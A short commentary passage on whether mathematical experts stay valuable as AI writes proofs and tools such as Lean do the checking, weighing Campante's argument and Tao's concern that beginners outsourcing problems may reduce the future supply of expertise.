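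Campante argues that a source becomes more valuable when the alternative gets worse faster. A mathematician who finds an AI-written proof hard to follow is still far better placed to understand it than a member of the public. He also considers the objection that people may not need to understand something if it works, and replies that experts would then have to test whether it does.

The comparison with newspapers is loose because the experiment measured demand for a trusted publication, not for experts who interpret proofs. Lean already does much of the checking that only specialists could once do, and other machines may take over the testing. Experts would then be valuable mainly for interpretation, and only to people who want it.

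High demand for experts' time also would not guarantee a supply of it. If beginners give machines the problems that used to build their expertise, as Tao fears, fewer expert hours could be available just as each hour becomes more valuable.
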